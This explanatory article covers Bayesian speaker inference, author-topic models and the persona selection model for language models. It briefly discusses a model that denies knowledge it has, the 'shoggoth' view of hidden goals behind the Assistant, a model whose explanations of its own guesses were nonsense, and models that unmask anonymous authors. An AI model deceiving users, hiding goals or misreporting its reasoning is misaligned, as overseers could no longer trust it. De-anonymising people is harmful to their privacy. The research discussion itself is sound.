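# Hierarchical latent variable models and how language models infer who is speaking

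## Why predicting text requires a guess about the speaker

How a text continues depends on who is producing it, and most text does not name its author. The author of an unsigned letter, for example, is a latent variable, a quantity that shapes data but isn't observed directly. A hierarchical latent variable model arranges such variables in levels. Each author has their own habits, and those habits follow a distribution across the population of authors. Statisticians built these models for schools, patients and writers long before chatbots existed, and researchers now use the same ideas to describe large language models, the systems behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

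A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, short strings of characters that may be a common word or a fragment of a rare one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes the model as just a conditional distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce longer text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

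Developers build a chat model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's numerical weights so that it assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. This produces a base model, which will continue a recipe as readily as a forum argument. In post-training, they train it further on dialogues between a user and a character labelled the Assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The Assistant is thus the default speaker of a chat model. A "speaker" here is any source to which a model attributes text, whether a living person, a character in a novel or the Assistant. A persona is a set of traits, beliefs and habits that go together and that a model can express as one speaker.

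### One passage, two speakers

Suppose a post on a web forum begins: "Tomorrow they will evacuate the chamber and drop the bowling ball and the leaf together. The first to land will be". A physicist would probably continue with "neither", since without air both fall at the same rate. Someone who has never thought about it would write "the bowling ball". Which continuation is likelier depends on who is writing, not just on grammar and physics, and the only clue to who is writing is the wording so far.

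The wording contains a clue, because physicists say "evacuate" for pumping the air out of a vessel, and most other people would say "empty". The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that either writer would be equally likely to write the rest of the passage.

| | Physicist | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Prior: share of forum writers | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood: probability of choosing "evacuate" | 0.48 | 0.03 |
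| Posterior: probability of the speaker, given "evacuate" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of continuing with "neither" | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The prior is the probability of each speaker before any text. The likelihood is the probability that a given speaker would produce the text observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each speaker, giving 0.096 and 0.024, then rescales these products to sum to one. The rescaled values are the posterior.

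The same calculation is simpler in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The prior odds on the physicist are 1 to 4, or −2 in base-2 logarithms. A physicist is sixteen times as likely as the other speaker to use the word "evacuate", which adds 4. The sum is +2, or odds of 4 to 1. Each further clue adds its own term if the clues are independent given the speaker, so a long text can outweigh almost any prior.

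When the speaker is uncertain, the posterior predictive forecasts the next word by averaging the speakers' forecasts, each weighted by that speaker's posterior probability. The probability that the next word is "neither" is therefore 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. Before the word "evacuate", the same average, weighted by the prior, was 0.26.

The example of the bowling ball and the leaf comes from Andreas, who gave a version of GPT-3 a short story about a character named Pat watching this demonstration. When the story called Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both objects fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. The correction comes from a better-informed narrator, so even this short passage has two speakers to keep apart.

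### Why training rewards the guess

Pretraining scores a model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. In the forum post example, if we count only whether the next token is "neither", the forecast of 0.74 has an average loss of 0.83 bits. A forecaster who assumed the writer was a physicist and answered 0.90 would average 0.98 bits, because one in five writers who use "evacuate" is a layperson. A forecaster who ignored the word "evacuate" and stayed at 0.26 would average 1.55 bits.

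This holds generally, and the proof takes a few lines. Let the data come from a two-stage process: draw a speaker s with probability p(s), then draw a text x from that speaker with probability p(x | s). Anyone who does not know s faces the mixture

ξ(x) = Σₛ p(s) p(x | s).

Now take any other predictor π. Averaged over texts from the process, its log loss exceeds that of ξ by

E[−log π(x)] − E[−log ξ(x)] = E[log(ξ(x)/π(x))] = KL(ξ ‖ π).

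The quantity on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so E[log(π/ξ)] is at most log E[π/ξ], which is at most log 1 = 0. It reaches zero only when π and ξ agree. The best possible predictor is therefore the mixture itself, and its forecast for the next token is

ξ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = Σₛ p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁, s) p(s | x₁…xₙ₋₁),

which is the posterior predictive. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give this argument with "task" in the place of "speaker". They attach two conditions: the network must be expressive enough to represent ξ, and training must fully converge. For the largest models they also list limited data and inputs unlike the training data as reasons why the match may fail.

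The theorem specifies what an ideal model predicts, but not how a network computes those predictions. Even an ideal model has some error that training cannot remove. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's expected error into a Bayes gap, the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor, and a posterior variance, the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. They prove that when the data mix several types of task, uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the context. Their setting is much simpler than language (numerical regression, squared error, and a simplified Transformer that weights all examples equally), but the split is also useful for speakers. A model may guess poorly about who is writing because the model is weak or because the text contains little evidence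 about the writer.

Andreas used a toy encyclopedia to test whether a network trained only on log loss forms something like a guess about the speaker. One third of the encyclopedia's authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions from a single author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles without labelling the authors. A linear classifier recovered the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy on new articles. When the initial state was set to the average for A-type articles, the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, as do the network's samples taken together, but the network had to learn that each article is consistent with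 one kind of author.

Frontier models can even guess which particular person wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Accuracy depended heavily on what the model had already learned about a person. On Reddit comments, it was right in all five repeated runs for 92.7% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of comments by users it rated wholly unfamiliar. Familiarity plays a role similar to that of the table's first two rows. If the model gives a speaker no prior weight, or has never encoded their habits, it will not rank that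 speaker first, however distinctive the text.

A model's wrong guesses can also be informative. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument in April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described how Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of 125 unpublished words. The model failed to identify a friend with little public writing from the friend's messages, but it guessed two other members of the same small chat group. This is an anecdote, but it is what we would expect if people who talk to each other share habits and the model has learned the group's habits. Piper also found the model's explanations for its correct guesses "often absolute nonsense", which is a reason to distinguish the inference from the model's explanation of it. Naming an author on request is also a different task from predicting the next token, so these results show that the text and weights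 together contain the information, but not that the model uses it in every prediction.

### In-context learning as implicit inference

The modern claim that language models perform Bayesian inference over something hidden goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which text in the context changes a model's behaviour while the weights stay fixed. In their example, the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 answered "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples.

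In Xie and colleagues' account, every pretraining document has a latent concept, such as the format of an encyclopedia biography, which runs from name to nationality to occupation. A concept θ is drawn from a prior, and a hidden Markov model then generates the document by moving at random between unobserved states and emitting a token at each one. The concept sets the transition probabilities. Pretraining data are therefore a mixture of hidden Markov models, and a language model that fits them must infer θ from the early part of a document to predict the rest. A prompt full of examples triggers the same inference. Xie and colleagues did not write about speakers, but the same mathematics applies if θ stands for a person instead of a format.

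The proof is difficult because prompts do not look like documents. A biography may go from "German" to "physicist" but almost never to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is an improbable event that makes the evidence less clear. Xie and colleagues show that, relative to the true concept, the weight on a rival concept behaves like exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r converges to a negative number, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially. This happens when the information inside each example outweighs the error from the joins, a condition they call distinguishability. The model's top prediction then converges to the best possible one as examples accumulate. When some rivals are too similar to the true concept to tell apart, Xie and colleagues instead bound the extra error, and the bound falls as the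 examples get longer.

The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family that generated the pretraining data. It also requires technical conditions on the marker that separates examples, and every transition must have nonzero probability under the true concept. When the concept is a speaker, the second assumption excludes any writer unlike everyone in the training data, which is often the interesting case. The theorem also covers only the most probable answer, which is a weaker result than getting all the probabilities right.

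Xie and colleagues trained small Transformers and recurrent networks on synthetic documents from five concepts to test whether the theory's predictions hold when a network only approximates the distribution. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when pretraining contained a single concept, when the transitions were random, and when the prompt came from a concept outside the five, so the mixture seems to matter, as the theory requires. Two findings fit the theory less well. A 16-layer Transformer reached 85% accuracy, while a 12-layer one with the same pretraining loss reached 81%, and a theory that assumes perfectly fitted models cannot address this difference. Reordering the same four examples could also change accuracy by 10 to 40%.

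Critics of the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian came to focus mainly on order. If observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster must give the same forecast for every ordering. It must also satisfy the martingale property, which means that its forecast stays the same on average when it updates on data drawn from its own predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property and concluded that these falsified the hypothesis.

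This looks right as a statement about exact inference. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept it in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, and measure how much the violations increase log loss. With 256 observations in the context, and after slight smoothing of the outputs, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction higher than that of an exact Bayesian forecaster. Simple counting would also do well with that many observations, so short contexts are a better test. In short contexts, the models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian forecast than to raw frequencies, but this is a weak comparison because raw frequencies give zero probability to anything not yet seen. These results suggest that the posterior predictive approximates what these models do on simple sequences of symbols. Nobody has measured the gap for a latent variable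 as rich as a human author.

A model can predict text much as a Bayesian would and still report incoherent beliefs when asked for its probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their beliefs as evidence came in and found that the stated probabilities generally violated Bayes' rule. When the models could reason at length and run code, their answers came close to the exact posterior, even in problems with no closed-form solution.

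### The persona selection model

The best-known version of this idea for chat models is informal. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas of real people, fictional characters, and real or imagined AI systems. Post-training then works like evidence about one persona, the Assistant. When developers train on a reply, hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the reply gain weight over the others. The result is still a distribution, which the text of each conversation narrows further. On this view, one can predict a chat model's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original, and they cite Andreas among their predecessors.

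The theorem about log loss does not extend to post-training, although post-training is also described in terms of priors and posteriors. The theorem covers prediction of text from a fixed process, whereas post-training often rewards replies that people prefer. Marks and colleagues themselves judge the strict claim that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a probability distribution "somewhat too strong". One of their experiments illustrates why. A user says that a coin flip will decide the model's next task. If it lands heads, the model will solve a dice problem, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variants of the set-up, the base model typically stayed near even odds. Pure prediction of the user's next word gives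 no reason to favour the outcome that the Assistant would like.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what, if anything, lies behind the persona, and say they are "genuinely uncertain" which is right. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other is the "operating system" view, in which the network only runs the simulation and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated characters. The coin flip does not decide between them, since the Assistant's preferences might influence other voices. One argument for the persona account is that post-training mostly draws out what the network already learned in pretraining, and Marks and colleagues expect this argument to weaken as post-training grows.

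The "router", a simple mechanism that picks which persona to express, lies between the two. They imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would read the same denial either way, but Bob's would be true, and the deception would come entirely from the router choosing him.

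## Writing down the levels: population, author, topic, document, character

So far this report has treated the speaker as a single hidden variable, but text varies at several levels at once. People write differently from each other, one person writes differently in a grant report than in a text message, and a novelist can write a conversation between two enemies. Statisticians worked out how to model such levels in the early 2000s, using collections of scientific papers. Their models are far simpler than language models, but every hidden quantity in them has a name, and a reader can follow the inference by hand.

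### Topics, authors, and both together

Latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003, treats a document as a mixture of topics. A topic is just a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A physics topic gives high probability to "vacuum" and "mass", and a cooking topic gives it to "salt" and "oven". To generate a collection of documents under LDA:

1. For each topic, draw a distribution over words, φ.
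2. For each document, draw a distribution over topics, θ.
3. For each word in the document, draw a topic from θ, then draw the word from that topic's φ.

The draws in steps 1 and 2 come from Dirichlet distributions, which produce random sets of proportions that sum to one. The number α controls how evenly a document tends to spread over topics, and β does the same for a topic's spread over words.

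LDA has no authors. Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues (2004), in *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents*, compare it with two models that do. The simpler one, the author model, has no topics. Each author has a distribution over words, and for each word in a document you pick one of its listed authors at random and draw the word from that author's distribution. The author-topic model puts a topic in between. For each word:

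1. Pick an author x at random from the document's listed authors.
2. Draw a topic z from that author's distribution over topics, θₓ.
3. Draw the word from that topic's distribution over words, φ_z.

LDA and the author model are both special cases of this model. If every document has a single author who wrote nothing else, the author's mixture of topics is also the document's mixture, and the model reduces to LDA. If every author has one private topic, step 2 involves no choice and the topic's words are the author's words, so the model reduces to the author model.

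The population level is the Dirichlet distribution that each author's topic mixture is drawn from. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues set this distribution by hand instead of estimating it from the data.

An author in this model affects the words only through the choice of topics, so two people with the same interests look identical, however differently they write. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues also deleted extremely common words before fitting the model, as is standard for topic models, but the frequency of those words is one of the features authorship specialists use to tell writers apart. The model therefore captures what authors write about but little of how they write. This confusion of author with topic also matters for language models.

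### Recovering the topics by counting

The data contain the words and the list of authors for each document. They do not show which author or topic produced each word. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues estimate this with Gibbs sampling, which starts by assigning every word to a random topic and a random author from its document's list. The sampler then visits the words one at a time and redraws each word's topic and author, treating all the other assignments as if they were correct. For an occurrence of word m, the probability of topic j and author k is proportional to

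(Wₘⱼ + β) / (Wⱼ + Vβ) × (Aₖⱼ + α) / (Aₖ + Tα).

Here Wₘⱼ is the number of other occurrences of word m now assigned to topic j, and Wⱼ is the total number of words assigned to topic j. Aₖⱼ is the number of words assigned to both author k and topic j, and Aₖ is author k's total. V is the size of the vocabulary and T is the number of topics. The left-hand fraction estimates how often topic j produces word m, and the right-hand one estimates how often author k uses topic j. The numbers α and β act as imaginary extra counts that keep every probability above zero and pull authors with few words toward the population average.

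Suppose Ana and Ben write a note together, using a vocabulary of five words. There are two topics, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, so Vβ and Tα both equal 1. The sampler has reached an occurrence of "salt" and has currently assigned the other 38 words as follows.

| | vacuum | mass | air | salt | oven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Topic 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 19 |

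Ana has 17 words in topic 1 and 2 in topic 2, and Ben has the reverse. For Ben and topic 2, the formula multiplies (8 + 0.2)/(19 + 1) = 0.41 by (17 + 0.5)/(19 + 1) = 0.875, which gives about 0.359. The other combinations work the same way.

| Author and topic | How often the topic gives "salt" | How often the author uses the topic | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, topic 1 | 0.01 | 0.875 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
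| Ana, topic 2 | 0.41 | 0.125 | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| Ben, topic 1 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Ben, topic 2 | 0.41 | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.854 |

The probability that Ben wrote this word is therefore 6/7. The sampler draws one of the four combinations with these probabilities, adds it to the counts and moves on to the next word. After many passes, the assignments are approximately draws from the joint posterior over all the hidden variables.

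The same counts show what each part of the model contributes. If the word had been "air", which both topics produce equally often, Ana and Ben would each have had probability 1/2. If Ana were the only listed author, "salt" would still belong to topic 2 with probability 0.85, because a physicist can mention cooking. The author model can't represent a physicist writing on an unusual subject, because topic 1 is private to Ana and topic 2 to Ben. Under that model, the single word "salt" would make the odds on Ben 41 to 1.

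### What it helps to know about an author

Rosen-Zvi and colleagues used two collections. One held 1,740 papers by 2,037 authors from the machine learning conference NIPS between 1987 and 1999, about 2.3 million words. The other held 162,489 abstracts by 85,465 authors from CiteSeer, a database of computer science papers. Most of the topics were easy to recognise. The reinforcement learning topic, for example, had Singh, Barto and Sutton as its most probable authors. One of the 100 NIPS topics corresponded to a research group rather than a subject. Its most probable word was "Hinton", and its authors were mostly Geoffrey Hinton and his former students and postdocs. The sampler groups words that tend to occur together for any reason, and researchers call these groups "topics" because they expect the reason to be a shared subject.

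Rosen-Zvi and colleagues compared the three models on 183 held-out NIPS papers. They gave each model some of the words in each paper and measured its perplexity on the remaining words. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per word. A model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 possible words has a perplexity of 1,000.

The author model did much worse than the other two. It needs a separate probability for each of 13,649 words for each of 2,037 authors, about 28 million in all, but the training papers contain only about 2 million words. An author-topic model with 100 topics needs about 1.6 million probabilities, because all authors share the topics.

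When only a few words of a paper were revealed, the author-topic model predicted the rest better than LDA did, since an author's earlier papers are a good guide to the next one. As more words were revealed, LDA overtook it, because LDA fits a new topic mixture to each document, while the author-topic model assumes that every paper resembles the author's previous work. This happened sooner when the models had more topics, because narrower topics make differences between an author's papers more obvious. This seems to me the study's most useful result for thinking about speakers. Knowing who wrote a text is valuable early on, but a model also needs a level for the particular document, which can differ from the author's average.

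The author-topic model can also be used to infer an unknown author. For each of the 102 test papers with a single author, Rosen-Zvi and colleagues calculated the perplexity under each of the 2,037 possible authors and ranked the authors by it. With 400 topics, the true author's average rank was within the top 20. This is the same inference as for the forum post in the previous section, but with 2,037 candidates, a uniform prior and a likelihood that can be calculated exactly from the fitted counts.

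### Two extensions

*A simple non-parametric Topic Mixture for Authors and Documents* (Bleier, 2012) removes the need to choose the number of topics in advance. It uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a prior over an unlimited number of topics of which only a few end up in use. All authors share a root distribution τ, which gives each existing topic a share and reserves the remainder for unused topics. When the sampler redraws a word's topic, the imaginary count for topic k is α times that topic's share of τ. The sampler can also open a new topic, in which each of the V words in the vocabulary starts with probability 1/V. A topic that loses all its words returns to the unused pool.

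In the example of Ana and Ben, let α be 1 and let τ give 0.45 to each existing topic and 0.10 to new ones. The chance that "salt" opens a new topic is then about 1 in 200, because the word is already probable under topic 2. A word that is improbable under every existing topic would be much more likely to open a new one.

Bleier's change also lets the sampler estimate the population level, τ, from all the authors together. An author with little text therefore starts from the topics that are popular overall, whereas the original model starts every author from an even spread over topics. The list of authors is still fixed, and Bleier did not test the model on any data.

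The Dynamic Author-Persona model adds a level between the population and the individual. Giaquinto and Banerjee (2018), in *Topic Modeling on Health Journals with Regularized Variational Inference*, built it for CaringBridge, a website where patients and caregivers post updates for friends and family during an illness. Its authors share a small set of latent personas, and each persona is a typical sequence of topics over time. The generative process has four steps:

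1. For each author, draw a distribution over personas.
2. For each persona, draw a mixture of topics for the first week, then let it drift at random from week to week.
3. For each journal entry, draw a persona from the author's distribution, then draw a mixture of topics close to that persona's mixture for that week.
4. For each word, draw a topic from the entry's mixture and a word from that topic.

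The model counts weeks from each author's first post, so two people who fell ill in different years can still share a persona. Step 3 also adds the document level that the author-topic model lacks, by giving each entry its own topic mixture close to the persona's.

Giaquinto and Banerjee fitted 25 topics and 15 personas to 114,532 entries by 2,000 frequent writers. One persona covers physical therapy, intensive care and weight over time, and fits both parents of premature babies and a writer whose relative had a rare nervous system disorder. Several personas cover cancer, some in clinical terms and one with many prayers. Of the writers, 71% had more than 90% of their weight on one persona, and another 27% were split evenly between two. The personas were this distinct only after Giaquinto and Banerjee penalized overlap between them. Without the penalty, "weather" was a leading topic in all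 15.

The reported gain in prediction is harder to trust. The average log-likelihood per word on held-out entries was −6.47 for the model with the penalty and −7.22 without it, compared with −9.23 for LDA and −8.82 for the better of two models that track topics over time. But giving equal probability to each of the 5,000 words in the vocabulary would score −8.52. All the rival models did worse than that, which suggests a problem in how they were fitted or scored. None of them used authors' names, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from shared personas and how much from knowing who is writing.

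### The same levels in a language model

The table extends these levels to the text that language models learn from. The match is loose in places, especially in the last two rows.

| Level | Nearest counterpart in the topic models | In the text a language model reads | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The prior over authors' mixtures, or Bleier's τ | The mix of people, institutions and fictional characters in the training data | The whole collection |
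| Author | An author's mixture of topics, θ | One writer's knowledge, opinions and habits | All of that writer's documents |
| Document type | A document's own mixture in LDA | An obituary, a forum thread, a chat transcript | One document |
| Character within a document | The author chosen for each word, x | A narrator, a villain, the user, the Assistant | That character's lines |
| Momentary tone | The topic chosen for each word, z | Sarcasm, panic, politeness | A sentence or a few |

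One way to write this as a generative process is

p(a) · p(d | a) · p(C | a, d) · ∏ₜ p(cₜ, mₜ | past, d, C) · p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a, d, cₜ, mₜ).

An author a chooses a type of document d and a cast of characters C with their traits. At each token t, some character cₜ is speaking in some tone mₜ, and the token xₜ depends on all of these and on the earlier tokens. A language model receives only the tokens, so the ideal forecast sums over the other variables, as the mixture in the previous section summed over speakers.

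The last factor includes both a and d because the author and the document type have to interact. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends. The paper treats this as one persona because the person responds to each situation in a consistent way, and persona and situation together predict the behaviour. The author-topic model cannot express this because it gives each author the same mixture of topics in every document.

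Four things change when we move from topic models to language models. The most obvious is that the authors' names are mostly missing. NIPS papers list their authors, whereas a web page may be anonymous, copied or heavily edited. A label can also hide several authors. In the post *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026) consider a chat model that developers fine-tune on answers from two teams, all labelled as the Assistant's. They suspect that uncertainty about which team's Assistant the model is supposed to be could produce "weird or conditional behavior". A commenter expected the model to learn two personas instead and switch between them easily, which would probably also disappoint the developers.

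Researchers can put the missing author variable back. Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, leave a language model's weights frozen and learn one latent vector for each person from that person's writing. They feed the vector to the model as a prefix, where a prompt would go. The vector has roughly the role of an author's θ, but they find it by gradient descent rather than by counting. An encoder trained on many people then predicts the vector for someone new. For 360 people outside the training set, Cho and Cheong had the conditioned model answer neutral questions and scored the answers on the four axes of the Myers–Briggs personality typology. The scores separated the two sides of an axis with an AUC of 0.782, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vectors also worked in a different model when only a new adapter was trained, so they seem to hold information about the person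 that isn't specific to one network. These results do not show that the model forms a similar variable by itself when it reads ordinary text.

A more direct approach is to give a base model some of the person's own words and rely on in-context learning. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, find that short samples of someone's dialogue are enough to get a base model to simulate that person. They argue that the more common method, asking a chat model to play a described person, gives stereotyped answers that vary too little. In terms of the table, the base model keeps a broad population and the dialogue picks out an author. But the base models could wander off the subject or lose track of the person's state of mind over a long context. Kang and colleagues got their best results by adding a chat model as a supervisor.

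Another difference is that topic models treat a document as a bag of words, ignoring word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same text. They also treat the words as independent once the topics and authors are known. In real text, words depend on each other in many other ways. A person who writes "evacuate" once will probably write it again in the next sentence, so the second occurrence is weaker evidence about the speaker than the first.

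One author can also voice several characters, the reverse of a co-authored paper. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story that a Claude base model continued. Linda wants an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, but doesn't know that he has been quietly pursuing it too. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, a predictor must track separately what Linda knows, what David wants and what kind of story the implied author is telling. David's traits are weak evidence about the author, who may be nothing like him.

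It may be unclear how many authors a text has. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* pointed out that a chat log without usernames looks like the work of one person, and that a machine translation implies an author different from the person who wrote the original.

Finally, nobody specifies a language model's latent variables in advance. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues built topics and authors into their model, and could list each topic's words. Researchers have to find out whether anything in a language model's weights and activations corresponds to an author. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points to a practical consequence for checking a network's internal estimates. With synthetic data, researchers can compare them with the exact posterior. They can't do this for a pretrained model, because its prior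 over personas is unknown.

### Training with and without a global latent

A controlled experiment can test whether levels in the data affect the network. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained pairs of small Transformers on artificial sequences that differ in whether the whole sequence shares a hidden variable.

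Each sequence has 16 segments of eight tokens. In the hierarchical version, a global latent with four possible values stays fixed for the whole sequence, much as an author does for a document. Each segment also has a local latent with 16 possible values, and the global latent makes some of them much more likely than others. The first six tokens of a segment depend only on the local latent. The seventh is a fixed cue. The eighth, the query token, depends on both latents, with a weight of 0.8 on the global one. To predict the query token well, a network must combine evidence from all the earlier segments. In the flat version, Rohweder and colleagues average over the global latent when computing the query token's probabilities, so the earlier segments no longer help predict it.

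The ideal inference here has a simple form. Write g for the global latent, ℓᵢ for the local latent of segment i and xᵢ for its tokens. Rohweder and colleagues show that

log p(g | x₁…xₘ) = log p(g) + Σᵢ eᵢ(g) − log p(x₁…xₘ),

where eᵢ(g) = log Σ p(ℓᵢ | g) p(xᵢ | ℓᵢ, g), with the sum running over the values of ℓᵢ. This is the same addition of independent clues as in the forum post, except that each term first averages over what its segment happens to be about.

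They then looked for three features that researchers often find in real language models. All three involve attention heads, the components of a Transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

- **Induction heads** look back to the previous occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The measure is the share of attention on that position in random test sequences.
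- **Function vectors** are activations that summarise the context in a reusable form. Rohweder and colleagues took a layer's attention output at the end of the earlier segments, added it to a run that saw only the final segment, and measured how much the score of the correct query token rose.
- **The Hydra effect** is compensation for damage. They switched off a head or a whole layer and measured whether later layers contributed more to the correct answer.

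Across ten pairs of six-layer networks, the scores for induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect in single heads were much higher after hierarchical training and close to zero after flat training. The differences in final value, peak and average over training were all significant at p < 0.001, and remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect sizes (the average difference within a pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences) ranged from 1.82 to 4.46. The Hydra effect was weaker when whole layers were switched off, and was not significant after the correction.

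The function vector is the closest of the three to an inferred speaker, because it carries what the earlier segments have in common. Its contrast is also the least surprising, because the earlier segments in the flat data hold nothing useful about the query token for such a vector to carry. The result for induction heads is more informative, because the test sequences were unrelated to the training data.

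Rohweder and colleagues also trained 17-million-parameter models on two larger artificial languages. In one, each token depends on the few before it. The other has a grammar with sections, paragraphs and sentences, and each document has its own set of frequent words. The model trained on the grammar developed induction heads at about 6,000 training steps, and its function vectors improved sharply at the same time. The other model developed neither. Induction heads developed in a similar way in OLMo-1B, a real language model, and in the grammar model. But the two artificial languages differ in much more than one latent variable, including how often words repeat within a document, so this comparison is less controlled than the smaller one.

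Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is an "absolute necessity" for these features, but I think that overstates what they found. The small experiment shows that adding a shared latent to one flat process was enough to produce the features, and it leaves open whether other kinds of data could do the same. It is still good evidence for the more modest claim that a network trained only to predict tokens develops different internal mechanisms when distant parts of a text share a hidden cause.

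### Should "persona" cover every source of text?

The global latent in that experiment had no opinions or goals, and it is disputed whether something like it should be called a "persona". Minder and colleagues complain that the meaning of the term "stays vague", and Warncke and colleagues ask for a good mathematical framing. A commenter on their post offered a very broad one, in which personas are all the distinct processes that generated text in the training data, and a process counts as distinct if recognising it lowers perplexity. By this definition, a Wikipedia article, an academic paper and some automated processes would all be personas.

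The argument for this definition is that it follows directly from the training objective, since log loss does not distinguish between people and formats. Another participant accepted it as a working definition but warned that the variables that identify how a document came about might not be the ones that shape a model's goals, beliefs and values. The commenter then narrowed the definition to processes that resemble agents or people. The combined editors of a Wikipedia page could still count, but an automated weather station seemed too far from anything human-like.

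Other definitions start from what researchers want to predict. The Center on Long-Term Risk loosely defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities". This definition is meant to capture generalisation, because if two traits go together in the training data, strengthening one may strengthen the other. Minder and colleagues define a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, and require it to include consistent values. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider the philosophical question of which things associated with a language model might count as minds. They require personas to be coherent and repeatable, so a character that a model plays for a few lines may not qualify.

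These definitions disagree less than they appear to, because they serve different purposes. The broad definition is right for predicting text, since leaving out weather stations would make the predictions worse. To predict conduct in a new situation, a variable has to carry traits that could show up there, and the format of a weather report has almost none. It helps to use "speaker" for any source of text and "persona" for a set of such traits, so that a weather station is a speaker with little or no persona.

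Wikipedia is harder to classify because its neutral tone, citations and avoidance of "I" go together reliably enough to meet the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition of a persona, although no single person is behind them. Being human-like is also a poor test for chat models, since Marks and colleagues cite evidence that internal features for chatbots and video game characters are often active when the Assistant speaks. The main disagreement is whether a network infers the style of an encyclopedia and the values of a person by the same mechanism. One commenter on *A Case for Model Persona Research* expected that it mostly does, and called a persona "just a particular kind of author". The commenter gave no evidence, but if this is right, we can learn a lot about personas from experiments on formats and topics.

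## Estimating a speaker from little text by partial pooling

A reader usually has to form an impression of a speaker from little text. One simple trait is how often someone hedges with words like "perhaps" or "I think". If a new speaker hedges in four of their first five sentences, the reader has to estimate from those five how often the speaker will hedge from now on.

The speaker's raw hedging rate is 0.8, but suppose the average across people is only 0.2. Without pooling, we ignore other people and estimate 0.8. Complete pooling treats everyone as identical, so the estimate is 0.2. Partial pooling combines the two rates, giving the speaker's own rate more weight as we see more of their sentences.

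### The weight on the speaker's own text

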